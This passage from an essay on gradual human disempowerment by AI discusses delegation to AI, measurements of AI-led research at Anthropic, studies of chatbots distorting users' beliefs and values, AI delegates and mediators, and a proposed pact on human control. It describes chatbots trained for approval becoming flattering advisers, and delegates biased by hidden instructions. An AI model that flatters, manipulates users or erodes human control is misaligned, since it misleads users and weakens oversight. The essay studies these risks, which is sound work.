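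This is a real gap in the argument, although the historical record is only partly encouraging. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Timing may be a bigger problem, because workers can put the most pressure on an employer before AI replaces them, when many of them still have little to complain about. By the time most people have a grievance, a strike may no longer cost anyone much.

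*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about the slow pace, since people could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes the opposite view. In its scenario, governments keep rushing to deal with visible emergencies while people's economic role shrinks unnoticed, and elected representatives end up approving whatever the algorithms recommend. The scenario is set around 2049 and rests on reasoning rather than data. People do sometimes solve slow problems, but usually after someone has drawn attention to them.

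### When delegation helps people judge

Handing a decision to AI can also increase people's control over what happens to them. A driver who follows satellite navigation may forget how to read a map but still arrives at the chosen place. Sharma and colleagues use navigation to distinguish losing a skill from losing power. They consider people disempowered when their beliefs are false, or when their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

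AI might also help people make better decisions themselves. Forethought describes tools that would trace where a claim came from, flag misleading rhetoric or give anyone forecasts as good as the best human forecasters'. It thinks AI could make public understanding much better or much worse, and that early differences would grow because people with good tools would find it easier to recognise better ones than people with bad tools would.

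But users may not be able to tell which tools are good. Participants in the persuasion experiments were very bad at judging whether an AI's claims were true. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. If companies train chatbots to win approval, they may produce flattering advisers instead of useful ones. For the same reason, the case for handing control to AI depends on people being able to check that it is well aligned, preferably beforehand.

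### Signs of growing delegation

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, covers the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

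The rise is steep, but it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. An AI developer also has more access to AI, and more staff who know how to use it, than almost any other employer, so the figure can't show how much a hospital or a ministry delegates. The measure of oversight is more relevant to human guidance, because a company that lets AI lead a tenth of its research may be less able to stop it than one that lets AI lead half.

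METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

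Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusion themselves. If the conclusion is right, institutions have less time to adapt than the word "gradual" suggests.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed what users delegated in about 400,000 programming sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division of labour may be healthy in programming, but in lawmaking, decisions about how to do something can be most of the substance. For example, the councilman in Porto Alegre decided that he wanted a bill on water meters and left the rest to ChatGPT.

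Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. In more than half of them, people delegated consequential tasks. These users may still have checked the work carefully afterwards, so the share doesn't measure how much judgement they gave up.

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure that more directly in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some, people asked Claude to script romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and the other severe problems were less common.

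In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic. The study also covers little about institutions, and a government could stop needing its citizens even if no chatbot ever misled them.

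For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. The best existing data series is labour's share of income, and its long stability suggests that people's economic role has not yet shrunk much. But it could give a late warning, because in one simplified model the researchers present, wages rise while AI automates the first tasks and collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

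### Rules, taxes and AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the income AI generates. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. *Position* argues for taxing AI use early, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax would provide money for people who lose their wages, but it would also leave them dependent on the state, as in the invented country.

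Another proposal is to give each person an AI delegate that argues for their interests. It could read every planning notice, object to the ones its owner would dislike and negotiate with other delegates at machine speed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests this could solve many problems of overseeing an AI-run state. People who have no time for politics might gain the most.

The delegate would have to represent its owner faithfully, though, and the owner might rarely check whether it did. Users who regretted sending AI-written messages had at least seen them first. The company supplying the delegates could also bias them with a hidden instruction, like the one in the basic income study. Even faithful delegates might make similar mistakes if they all ran on the same model. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a million delegates whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would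 provide no more information than ten independent people.

### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people deliberate without speaking for them. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members then criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it.

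The study's 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Many also moved closer to a shared position. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

A 56% preference is a modest lead, but a mediator that merely matched a human one would be valuable because it could serve thousands of groups at once. Participants also stated their own opinions and judged the result, so a mediator preserves more human guidance than a delegate does. But agreement doesn't guarantee good judgement. When the Zurich students saw each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together without becoming significantly more accurate. Whoever runs the mediator could also favour certain wordings, and a state that no longer needs its citizens can ignore their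 consensus, however well drafted it is.

### The call for humans to keep control

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

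An international agreement is the right kind of remedy for competitive pressure, the fourth premise. A country that restrains itself alone may fall behind, but a rule that binds all the main rivals, like the rule on airline pilots, puts each of them at less of a disadvantage. However, regulators would find it much harder to check whether a minister understood a law before signing it, or whether a general could still fight without AI, than to check whether a cockpit has two pilots. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans formally remain in charge, so an agreement that required only a human signature would do nothing to prevent it.
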